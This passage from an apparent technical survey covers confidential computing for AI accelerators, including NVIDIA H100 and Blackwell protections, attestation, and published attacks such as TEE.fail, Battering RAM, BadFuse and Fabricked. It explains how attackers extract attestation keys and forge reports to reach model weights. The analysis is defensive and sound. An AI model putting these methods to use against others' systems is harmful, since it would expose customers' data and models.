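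NVIDIA says that its next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too. It has announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72, planned for 2026, will protect the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections of a whole rack. A rack has many more of these connections than a single server, so protecting them would leave an attacker with physical access fewer unprotected places to tap. AMD advertises encrypted communication between GPUs for its MI350 generation, launched in 2025. The specification for UALink, an open alternative to NVLink that AMD supports, also includes encryption.

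These descriptions come from the companies themselves, as do most statements about how much the protections slow the hardware. NVIDIA says Blackwell is almost as fast with its protections on as with them off. A more useful test for AI developers would compare how long a full training step takes on many GPUs with the protections on and off, because training depends heavily on the links between GPUs.

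The size of the packets gives some idea of the cost on PCIe, though it does not replace a measurement. Zhu and colleagues give the size of a packet's header as 16 bytes and its maximum data as 512 bytes. IDE adds a 4-byte prefix and the 12-byte check value, so a full packet grows by

16 / (16 + 512) ≈ 3%.

A packet with 64 bytes of data grows by 16 / 80 = 20%. IDE can reduce this to an average of 5.5 extra bytes per packet, or about 7%, by using one check value for up to eight packets. The link therefore loses little capacity on large transfers such as model weights, but could lose much more on many small messages. These figures exclude any delay from the encryption itself.

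Switches can also limit what encryption achieves between accelerators. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can add up the gradients from several GPUs, which saves the GPUs from sending every gradient to each other. A switch that uses ordinary addition has to decrypt the gradients or receive them unencrypted. Security then depends on the switch as well, whereas a PCIe switch can forward a selective stream without decrypting it. Even if every link is encrypted, the timing of traffic can reveal information.

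## How a protected virtual machine and a GPU are joined

A confidential virtual machine blocks access to its memory from everything outside the CPU's protection, including devices, so a GPU cannot read the data it is supposed to work on. One solution is to use IDE and TDISP, which let an approved device access that memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which NVIDIA (2024) released for general use on the H100 GPU, works without them. The virtual machine encrypts data before it leaves the protected memory, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

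Ordinary CUDA programs run in this mode without changes, but the driver, the firmware and the chip all had to change, and NVIDIA publishes few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, have reconstructed much of the system from outside the company. They published their first version in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and presented a revised one, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the MLSys conference in 2026.

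### Starting the GPU

Several units on the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks other firmware. The GPU system processor, which GPUBreach exploited, manages the GPU and sets up encryption keys with the driver. A third processor, SEC2, verifies commands and wipes memory. The copy engines move data and can encrypt it as they do. NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks differ on which processor produces the attestation report, and Gu and colleagues could not determine which one does. The answer matters little to customers because they have to trust all these units anyway.

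An H100 starts in confidential mode as follows:

1. The operator turns the mode on and resets the GPU. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the GPU's memory stays locked until the firmware has wiped it, so the next user cannot find anything left by the previous one.
2. The Foundation Security Processor starts from read-only code, which checks the signature on its firmware. Some boards have a separate chip that checks it too. The driver then supplies the system processor's firmware, which starts only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature.
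3. A firewall on the GPU blocks most of the routes by which a host normally reads and changes a GPU's settings and memory.
4. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the system processor, and the two agree on a shared secret.
5. Both sides derive a set of keys from that secret.
6. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report. If it is satisfactory, the user marks the GPU as ready and programs can start.

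The fourth step uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. Both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The driver chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p. The GPU chooses a secret b and does the same with g^b. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get

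g^(ab) mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the driver sends 4, the GPU sends 10, and both compute the shared secret, 18. An eavesdropper sees only the 4 and the 10. Anyone could find the secret by trial and error with numbers this small, so real systems use enormous numbers or a related calculation on curves.

The exchange doesn't show who is at the other end. A malicious host in the middle could agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, then read everything it passed along. The driver can prevent this by checking that the GPU's certificate belongs to the chip at the other end of the session.

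On an H100, the system processor and SEC2 each use six keys. Each of the eight copy engines has separate keys for the two directions of travel, and for ordinary programs and the kernel, which makes

6 + 6 + 8 × 2 × 2 = 44.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read every position in the 16-megabyte area through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of about 4.2 million positions returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA does not document what these positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them open is safe. According to Nertney, the GPU also restricts the server's management controller (BMC) to general information about the card's health. A hacked BMC should therefore not be able to read a customer's data from the GPU.

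GPU attestation works much like CPU attestation. The factory burns a unique identity key into each H100. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign a report containing 64 measurements. Software in the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates and compares the measurements with reference values. The driver supplies three of the certificates, including NVIDIA's root certificate at the top of the chain. The software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. NVIDIA also runs the services that provide the reference values and the list of revoked certificates, so the customer depends on the company at every step.

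### What crosses the link and what stays readable

The virtual machine sets aside part of its memory, called a staging buffer or bounce buffer, that the host and the GPU can both read. To send a batch of training data, the virtual machine encrypts the batch in its private memory and copies the result to the buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted batch by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it in its own protected memory. The GPU sends results back the same way.

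The encryption method is AES-GCM, as in IDE. A PCIe analyser like the one Zhu and colleagues used to steal models would record only encrypted weights. But IDE encrypts everything on the link automatically, whereas here the software has to encrypt each kind of data before putting it in the buffer, so any kind the developers leave out stays readable.

The GPU has to decrypt data before it can compute on it. About 90% of an H100's memory can form a protected region, and the GPU's firewall keeps the host out of it. Once a calculation has used this region, it cannot access memory outside it, which stops a program from copying secrets to an unprotected area. But Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 does not encrypt this memory while it is in use. Model weights, inputs and gradients are stored there as plaintext.

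NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections between the processor and its HBM. Gu and colleagues consider this attack very difficult and likely to destroy the GPU. However, an attacker who owns thousands of GPUs can afford to ruin a few of them to steal one valuable model. Host memory needs encryption more urgently than HBM because it sits on removable modules.

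*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's B100, from the Blackwell generation, also encrypts HBM. The paper did not test this because it found no cloud company offering a B100 in confidential mode.

### Six routes with separate protections

Gu and colleagues used an H100 attached to a virtual machine on an AMD server. They added code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record what passed through them. CUDA is closed-source, so they replaced the encryption library it relies on with a version that recorded how the library was used. They also examined the shared memory from the host, as a dishonest operator would, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents.

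Researchers found six routes between the CPU and the GPU, which NVIDIA had built for different purposes when the host was still trusted. For instance, the driver could write directly to GPU memory, and the GPU fetched its commands from ordinary host memory. Confidential mode blocks both. To keep existing programs working, NVIDIA replaced each one separately instead of designing a single protected route.

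| Route | What it carries | What the host may still see or change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Requests to manage the GPU | Message headers and positions in the queue | Team saw the exposed data; inferred that changing them could disrupt commands |
| Transfers through the system processor | Small amounts of driver data | Approximate size, from the time taken | Team measured the timing; did not recover any secrets |
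| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | When the GPU records a fault | Team saw the exposed counter; rated the risk low |
| Unified memory | Commands that move pages and update page tables | SEC2's command queue and completion signals | Team found them unprotected; inferred possible tampering |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | The commands and their completion signals | Team found them unencrypted; inferred that a host could alter the signals |
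| CUDA | Weights, training data and program code | Unknown | Team saw which keys CUDA obtains, but not the full process |

The driver sends commands to the system processor through a queue in shared memory. It puts each encrypted command into one or more slots. A number beside the queue shows how far the driver has written, and another shows how far the system processor has read. These numbers are metadata, or information about the messages, and Gu and colleagues found that they are not encrypted. The message headers, which include each message's sequence number and length in slots, are also unencrypted.

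A dishonest operator can therefore see when the driver sends commands and the length of each one. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command, and say that the type of a command longer than one slot can often be identified from its length. The operator could learn when a program starts or reserves memory, for example, but not the weights.

The host can also change the numbers. It cannot write a command of its own because it lacks the key, but it might make the system processor skip a genuine command, repeat it or read it out of order. The three PCIe flaws similarly involved genuine messages that arrived at the wrong time. Gu and colleagues propose encrypting the metadata too. They confirmed that the metadata were visible, but reported no attack that changed them to make the GPU do something harmful.

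The second route leaks less. The team timed 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone watching the queue might be able to tell a large transfer from a small one. Making both take the same time would hide the difference but slow down the small ones.

Unified memory, which lets the CPU and the GPU use the same addresses while the driver moves pages between them, was complicated to preserve in confidential mode. Previously, the driver wrote its commands in shared memory and gave a copy engine their location. Now the command queue has to be inside the GPU's protected memory, where the driver can't write. The driver therefore first sends signed commands to SEC2, which sets up 16 pairs of protected channels. These channels then fetch, decrypt and run the driver's later commands.

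SEC2's own queue remains unencrypted and unsigned in shared memory. A host could make it point to other commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature. In 2025, Gu and colleagues concluded that an attacker could only stop the GPU from working, which is outside NVIDIA's threat model. The 2026 version of their paper calls the same weakness a partial loss of integrity. Neither version describes a successful attack, so the new wording reflects a different judgement of the risk rather than evidence of greater damage.

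SEC2 also wipes memory when a program frees it. It can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so the signal it sends when it finishes wiping is unprotected. A host that forged this signal might cause the driver to treat memory as clean before it had been wiped. The team did not demonstrate this attack, and NVIDIA has not explained why SEC2 cannot encrypt.

Gu and colleagues learned least about the CUDA route, which carries the most valuable data. They saw that CUDA obtains keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, and inferred that it uses them to protect weights and program code. They call this speculation because most of the work happens in closed software. They found no leak on this route but could not check it thoroughly enough to rule one out.

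The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Neither version of the study mentions a reply, so it is unclear which weaknesses NVIDIA accepts or plans to fix.

### A test on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested whether a remote customer could verify both the CPU and the GPU before sending any work. It used early-access machines on Google Cloud with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs, and found the same 44 active keys as the IBM team.

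Intel offers a service that should check both components together, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time. CENSUS therefore linked the two procedures itself:

1. The customer sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a certificate for encrypted connections. It obtains a signed CPU report that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The customer checks the report and connects using that certificate. The matching hash shows that the connection leads to the virtual machine described in the report.
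4. The virtual machine confirms that the GPU is in full confidential mode, not a developer mode that leaves performance counters readable. It then has the GPU attest and passes on a signed token.
5. The customer checks the token with NVIDIA's attestation service and uploads the work over the same connection.

The procedure worked, but the GPU's report, which covers its firmware, does not prove that the driver in the virtual machine is genuine. That driver sets up the session and handles the keys, so a malicious one could leak data even if the GPU passed every check. The CPU side has to verify the driver, for example by checking the virtual machine's disk against a known hash. The GPU's attestation is therefore useful only if the CPU's attestation is sound, and an attacker who obtains the CPU's signing keys can undermine both.

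Some measurements were also hard to interpret. CENSUS rebuilt one of Intel's attestation programs from source code and got the expected hash. It could not do the same for the TDX module, which protects the virtual machine, because Intel had provided no way to reproduce the module. Google did not publish the source code of its virtual machine firmware. A customer could confirm that the expected version was running but could not verify what it did.

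Intel can also derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key, so it could sign a false report that passes the usual checks. CENSUS thinks this is unlikely, but a customer who doesn't trust Intel cannot rule it out by checking signatures. Customers who use Intel's checking service also rely on that service to work correctly. CENSUS found a bug in it during the test and advises customers to compare the service's answer with the original report.

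NVIDIA's guide specified driver version 550, and the virtual machine crashed when CENSUS installed version 565. Operators of such a system may have to delay security updates until NVIDIA supports them in confidential mode. CENSUS also could not divide the GPU among several virtual machines, and did not find out whether Google, the driver or the hardware prevented it. CENSUS ran these tests in early 2025, so later versions may have fixed some of these problems.

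### Several GPUs and the Blackwell generation

The first general release of confidential computing for the H100 gave a confidential virtual machine only one GPU, which is not enough for the largest models. NVIDIA later added a Protected PCIe mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. It assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine, which checks attestation reports from both the GPUs and the switches. NVLink traffic stays unencrypted in this mode to save time, but no other customer shares the links.

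Encrypting traffic between GPUs requires more keys, and Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to need its own. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs, while the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack would form 2,556 if every pair had to communicate directly.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated circuits, but the software to use them came later than the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed the B200 only in a single-GPU configuration with a staging buffer. A user on NVIDIA's forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, could not get NVLink to work in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The user was told that support would come in a later release, and a user afterwards confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA now says its B200 and B300 servers support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

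Direct GPU access to the virtual machine's memory has taken longer. NVIDIA describes Blackwell as the first GPU capable of it, but Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still sent encrypted data only through staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow. A customer who buys a Blackwell GPU may therefore still be using staging buffers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin generation as supported, but customers would need to check which functions work with their CPU and driver.

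### What protection costs in speed

The arithmetic itself is almost as fast in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But text generation was 13% to 22% slower for language models that use all their weights for each word, and up to 25% slower for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights at a time.

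The study traces these losses to the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. AI software normally saves time by moving data while the GPU calculates, but in confidential mode the transfers have to take turns. As a simplified example, suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and a transfer takes 2. If they overlap completely, the whole step takes 10 milliseconds. If one has to wait for the other, it takes 12, and the GPU completes

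1 − 10/12 ≈ 17%

fewer steps per second.

Tasks that mainly move data slow down more. Language models store intermediate results from earlier in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. Moving these results back to the GPU took 131% longer in confidential mode. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model, took 287 seconds with the standard software, although the hardware could have moved that much data in well under a minute. The study's software changes reduced these delays on both Blackwell systems tested.

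Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also found that the software made a large difference. They compared protected and unprotected runs on the same B200 server, using an Intel TDX virtual machine for the protected runs. Confidential mode reduced the output of language models by 30% to 40% with standard software, but by only 1% to 3% with suitable settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA likewise reports up to 98% of normal performance.

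A well-configured system can achieve the lower figures, but a customer who only turns the mode on may lose far more. All the figures are for running finished models, not training them.

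## Attacks on the CPU's protection that void the GPU's attestation

A GPU's attestation is useful only if the CPU's attestation is sound, because software in the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU and sets up the encrypted session with it. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, that software may not be running in a TEE, and a genuine GPU report cannot reveal this.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers forged attestation reports for both Intel and AMD server processors. Some attacks need an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its socket. Others need only control of the host's software and firmware.

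### Memory encryption without a counter

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before writing them to the host's memory modules. In simplified form, it turns a 16-byte block of data p into

c = E(p ⊕ t) ⊕ t,

where E is the AES cipher with a secret key and t is a number calculated from the block's physical address. Two equal blocks at different addresses therefore look different. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext until the key changes. Engineers call this deterministic encryption. PCIe encryption avoids the problem by including a counter that changes with every packet.

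Suppose a program writes one bit to the same address four times, and an attacker knows the first two values because the program always starts the same way:

| Write | Bit | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (known) | 8F | 8F |
| 2 | 1 (known) | 3C | D1 |
| 3 | 1 (secret) | 3C | 07 |
| 4 | 0 (secret) | 8F | B4 |

Without a counter, the attacker recognises the third and fourth bits without breaking the cipher. With one, the ciphertexts show no pattern.

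A 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for a complete dictionary, so the method works only where a program stores one of a few possible values. But encryption software often does this when it uses a secret key.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

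### Reading and redirecting memory traffic

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* had already shown that an attacker watching memory traffic could learn about a protected program from the addresses it used, which the processor did not encrypt. But earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs argued that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such attacks. Three projects published in September and October 2025 showed that this was wrong.

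| Attack | Memory and protection | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Interposer that only observes, under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Interposer that redirects addresses, under €50 | Corrupted or replayed encrypted memory; read and wrote SGX memory at will |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Interposer that only observes, under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

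The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited deterministic encryption much as in the example above. The attack took about 45 minutes, according to Briefly's news summary *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The team used the stolen key to forge SGX reports and decrypt data on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret.

Battering RAM built on BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the same researchers. In BadRAM, the attacker changes a memory module's description to list twice its real capacity. Some pairs of addresses then lead to the same memory cells, so the attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address in a pair. De Meulemeester's *BadRAM* reports a cost of about $10. In response, Intel and AMD added a startup check for duplicate addresses.

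The Battering RAM interposer passes this check because it behaves normally at first and turns malicious later, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). It then redirects requests for protected memory to a location the attacker controls. The attacker can also save an encrypted block and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt it correctly because the key and address are the same. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM. The first flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit had a similar cause, since the toolkit also checked something that an attacker could change afterwards.

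Both DDR4 attacks on Intel involved its third-generation Xeon processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). TEE.fail, by members of the WireTap team, showed that DDR5 does not protect newer servers, even though it is faster and harder to observe. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The equipment could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules with two channels each before it enables SGX or TDX. Chuang and colleagues therefore changed the host's operating system to put the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They also emptied the processor's cache repeatedly so that the data had to cross that channel, and paused the protected program at chosen moments. An attacker needs administrator rights on the host and access to its memory sockets, and the machine's owner has both.

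Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small protected program on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. It has a signing key that Intel certifies for that particular processor. For each signature, it also chooses a secret one-time number k. In the standard method, ECDSA, half of the signature is

s = (z + r·d) / k mod n,

where d is the private key, z is derived from the message, r is the other half of the signature and n is a public constant. Everyone can see s, z and r, so anyone who learns k can calculate the private key:

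d = (s·k − z) / r mod n.

The program reads k a few bits at a time and uses each group to pick an entry from a table. With four-bit groups, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit k would need 64 lookups. The team built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and used it to recognise which one the program picked each time. This let them recover the key from a single signature.

The processor had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", so the result was not due to a missing update. The team also attacked a server processor from Zen 5, AMD's newest generation at the time. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. An interposer can still observe the encrypted data on its way to the memory module, and the team extracted a signing key from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine.

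### A genuine GPU report for an unprotected machine

With the extracted Intel key, an attacker can certify an attestation key of their own and use it to sign any SGX or TDX report. Chuang and colleagues used this to deceive customers of protected GPUs. They tested two programs that relied on dstack, a toolkit for running containers inside TDX. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, documents in which users can run code, and the other was a front end for a language model. The deception works as follows:

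1. The attacker runs the program on a machine without any TEE protection.
2. The attacker writes a TDX report that describes the expected confidential virtual machine, and signs it.
3. The attacker adds a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.
4. The customer checks both reports, finds valid signatures from Intel's and NVIDIA's certificate chains, and sends the data.

The attacker can then read everything the customer sends, including prompts and model weights. The team did not need to extract a GPU's key or break its encryption. NVIDIA's report was true, since it came from a real GPU in confidential mode, but that GPU was not doing the customer's work.

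Software in a real confidential virtual machine would have refused the other computer's GPU, because the software could not set up an encrypted session with that GPU's certified key. But the attacker controlled the software and could skip this step. TDISP, the newer way to attach a device, would probably not help either, because it also relies on a protected module in the CPU to check the device, and the customer relies on the CPU's attestation to know that this module is genuine.

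An attacker who extracts one processor's signing key can forge reports for many machines, because the attacker can sign them anywhere. But all the forged reports would carry that processor's certificate, so a customer who records which processors they have dealt with could notice one that appears to be in many places at once.

Protecting the attestation key would not be enough. All the computers that process transactions on the Secret network share one master key, which they keep in SGX memory. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to take a key directly from one computer's protected program, and used that key to obtain the network's master key. An AI company that gave all its servers the same key to decrypt a model would take a similar risk.

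### The root key of AMD's EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted an attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors without opening the server. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP, the version of AMD's protection that checks for tampering.

Each chip has a root seed, a secret number from which it derives its signing keys. The read-only start-up code hashes this seed repeatedly, and passes only the result to the next layer of firmware. If s₂₅₅ is the root seed and H is the hash function, the seed for each older version is

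s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = H(sᵥ).

Version 10 therefore gets the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets it hashed 244 times. Newer firmware can calculate an older version's seed by hashing its own seed further, but older firmware cannot reverse a hash to get a newer version's seed. An attacker who takes over version 10 can sign reports only as version 10 or older, and customers can refuse those.

Shen and Qin first took over very old firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, the small processor that manages SEV-SNP and signs its reports. On Milan, AMD signs this firmware in encrypted form, so an attacker who changes the decryption key can change what the processor runs without invalidating the signature. A wrong key normally produces nonsense, but after about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, the researchers could expect to find one that turned the first four bytes into a jump to code they had placed in memory.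 The search took a few minutes on average.

AMD had known of the underlying flaw since 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number, so an attacker who rolled back to the old firmware got only an old seed. Shen and Qin agree that this would have contained their first attack, but their second, BadFuse, removed that limit.

The chip stores its root seed in fuses, which are first set at the factory. Setting a fuse permanently changes a 0 to a 1. AMD stops later firmware from reading these fuses but not from setting more of them. An attacker can therefore set one fuse and restart the machine. If the derived key changes, the bit was 0; otherwise, it was already 1. After repeating this for all 256 bits, the attacker knows the original seed. The attack destroys the chip's own copy by turning every bit to 1, but the attacker can still use the original to sign reports.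 AMD had designed a checksum that could have exposed such changes, but the chips shipped with it disabled.

The researchers could also get the seed by setting other fuses so that the chip accepted their public key in place of AMD's, then giving it firmware they had signed as version 255. With either method, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, even one that AMD has not released.

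The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. Shen and Qin installed their replacement firmware through the server's management controller (BMC), so an attacker who had broken into both the BMC and the host might be able to do this remotely. They tested the EPYC 7413. The next two generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, also check the firmware after decryption, which blocks the first stage. Shen and Qin did not test whether the fuses in those generations have the same weakness.

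AMD replied in April 2026 that BadFuse required no action because it depended on a flaw that was already public. This reply is unconvincing because AMD had made the old flaw tolerable by keeping the root seed away from old firmware, and BadFuse gives an attacker that seed. AMD also cannot change the chip's read-only code. A customer who wants protection from the operator would do better to refuse Milan processors.

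### Fabricked

Zen 5 processors were vulnerable to another software-only attack, through the connections inside the processor. AMD builds its server processors from several small chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which sends each request either to memory or to a device. The motherboard's start-up firmware, the UEFI, sets the routing rules for devices because its maker knows which devices are attached. AMD does not trust this firmware and expects the Secure Processor to detect dangerous settings.

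*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) found that it did not detect all of them. The attack targeted the reverse map table, which records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The hardware checks this table to stop the host from changing a protected machine's memory. The Secure Processor fills in the table when it turns on SEV-SNP.

The team changed the UEFI so that it left the routing rules unlocked, then added a device rule covering the table's addresses. The fabric applied device rules first to requests from the Secure Processor, even when those requests were meant for memory. The Secure Processor's entries therefore never reached the table, which kept the contents the attacker had prepared, while SEV-SNP appeared to start normally.

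With control of the table, the attacker can change the record that the Secure Processor keeps for each virtual machine. One bit in this record turns on a debug mode in which the host can read and write the machine's memory. The record is encrypted, but any change to the right block has a 50% chance of setting that bit, so the expected number of attempts is

1 / 0.5 = 2.

The team needed an average of 1.97 attempts across 1,006 runs, and the whole process took about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts.

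The same record contains the measurement that appears in the attestation report. The researchers started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a harmless one before the malicious machine requested a report. This worked every time. The Secure Processor then signed the false report with its real key, so the attacker did not have to steal the key.

An attacker needs control of the host's software and UEFI, but no physical access. Cloud companies have that control, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from them. The team tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They lacked suitable boards for Zen 3 and Zen 4, and did not try the attack on a commercial cloud. They could not examine Intel's equivalent because Intel does not publish enough about it.

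AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates its publication to April 2026. AMD told the researchers that it could mitigate the flaw. They suggest that the Secure Processor should refuse to start SEV-SNP until the routing rules are locked, and then check the rules again. Correcting the order in which the fabric applies its rules might require a new processor.

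Neither of these AMD projects included a GPU. But the driver inside a confidential virtual machine holds the keys that encrypt traffic between the machine and the GPU. A host that used Fabricked to read the machine's memory could probably find those keys, while the GPU continued to pass its own attestation.

### For whom physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to withstand them, a limit it had described in 2021, and it did not issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. This reasoning does not apply to Fabricked or the Milan attack, because both stay within the access that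 SEV-SNP is designed to withstand.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating three roles: one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data. If physical attacks are out of scope, the party that runs the chip also has to secure part of it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that customers then have to trust the cloud provider to keep people away from the hardware, but treat the same company as an attacker when it controls the virtual machines.

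This is reasonable for an AI developer who rents machines from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or careless administrators. A hacker who takes over the cloud's software remotely cannot install an interposer. A technician could, but would also need control of the host's operating system, and a large company can give physical access and operating system control to different people. The company itself would risk its reputation and future business if customers discovered such an attack. That deterrent is weaker if the model is exceptionally valuable or a government orders the company to help.

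The exclusion makes much less sense when the customer distrusts the operator. In many blockchain networks, anyone can join with their own machine if it passes attestation, so the attacker may have the server at home. A similar problem arises with a small company that rents out GPUs from an unknown building, or an owner who has to prove something to a regulator.

Even when a service runs in a reputable cloud, its users may not be able to tell. For example, a company that offers a chatbot on rented confidential machines knows where the machines are, but its users see only an attestation report, which does not include the location. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that these users have no basis for judging the physical protection on which the report depends.

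### Fresh encryption and proof of location

The most direct remedy for WireTap and TEE.fail is to encrypt memory differently on every write. The processor would need to store a counter for each block. If every 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, the counters for 1 terabyte of data would occupy

1,024 GB × 8/64 = 128 GB.

The processor would also have to stop an attacker from restoring an old counter together with the old data, which requires more checks and memory traffic. De Meulemeester notes that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong encryption. Intel says microcode cannot change the encryption circuit, so existing servers cannot get stronger encryption through an update.

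Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that helps against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It adds a check value to the memory, but the ciphertexts still repeat, so it would not stop an interposer that only observes. Manufacturers could also put the memory in the same package as the processor, as they do with HBM on GPUs. That would leave no socket for an interposer, but the package would limit how much memory fits, and owners could not add more later.

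Until such hardware is available, customers can try to verify that a machine is somewhere nobody can tamper with it. Rezabek and colleagues' system links the CPU's attestation to a second one from a TPM, a separate security chip that records how a machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key. The customer compares the two sets of measurements to check that they describe the same machine, so an attacker should not be able to combine a report from a server at home with one from a rented cloud machine.

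The prototype was built for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It would not yet work with SEV-SNP, which records what a virtual machine contains when it starts but not what it loads later. The TPM also adds weaknesses, since earlier researchers have extracted TPM keys by measuring response times.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses a shared register instead. Its members record which processor is at which site, and a majority must approve each entry. Someone may have to visit the site to confirm the entry. This suits organisations that do not trust each other, but registering a large fleet this way would be slow.

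*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler check. Every processor with a current TEE has a unique identity number, which appears in the manufacturer's certificate or the attestation report. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that number. A customer checks the attestation as usual, then compares the processor's number with the one in the organisation's certificate.

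An attacker who extracts a key from a processor at home can still sign false reports, but the reports carry that processor's number, which the organisation has not certified. On Intel TDX, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds, while a signed statement from a TPM chip took about 550. Sakurai's program supports Intel, AMD and Arm, although he could test the Arm version only in emulation because no hardware was on sale. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors, but AMD's is intended only for cloud companies.

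TEE Anchor does not measure where a machine is. The customer has to trust that the organisation guards its servers, and that nobody extracted a key from a server before the organisation bought it. The organisation must also revoke a machine's certificate when it sells the machine. An organisation that wants to cheat can certify a server and then install an interposer in it.

Location checks also do little against Fabricked, because the false report comes from a certified processor in the right building. Customers would have to insist on corrected firmware, which they can check by the version number in the report. But on a Milan processor, an attacker with the root seed can forge that number too.

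## Leaks through shared accelerator hardware

WireTap and TEE.fail showed that an attacker can learn secrets from encrypted memory traffic without breaking the cipher. Accelerators can also leak information while every protection works as intended. The attacker may need only a program that reads memory it is allowed to use and times its own work, or an antenna near the chip. Encrypting the links does not prevent these leaks, because it does not hide when data move or how long a transfer takes.

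Some of these leaks reveal a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. A competitor who learns the architecture without the weights saves design work but still has to train the model. Zhu and colleagues recovered both the architecture and the weights from unencrypted PCIe traffic, but most attacks through shared accelerators have revealed only parts of the architecture or which program was running.

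### Memory left uncleared

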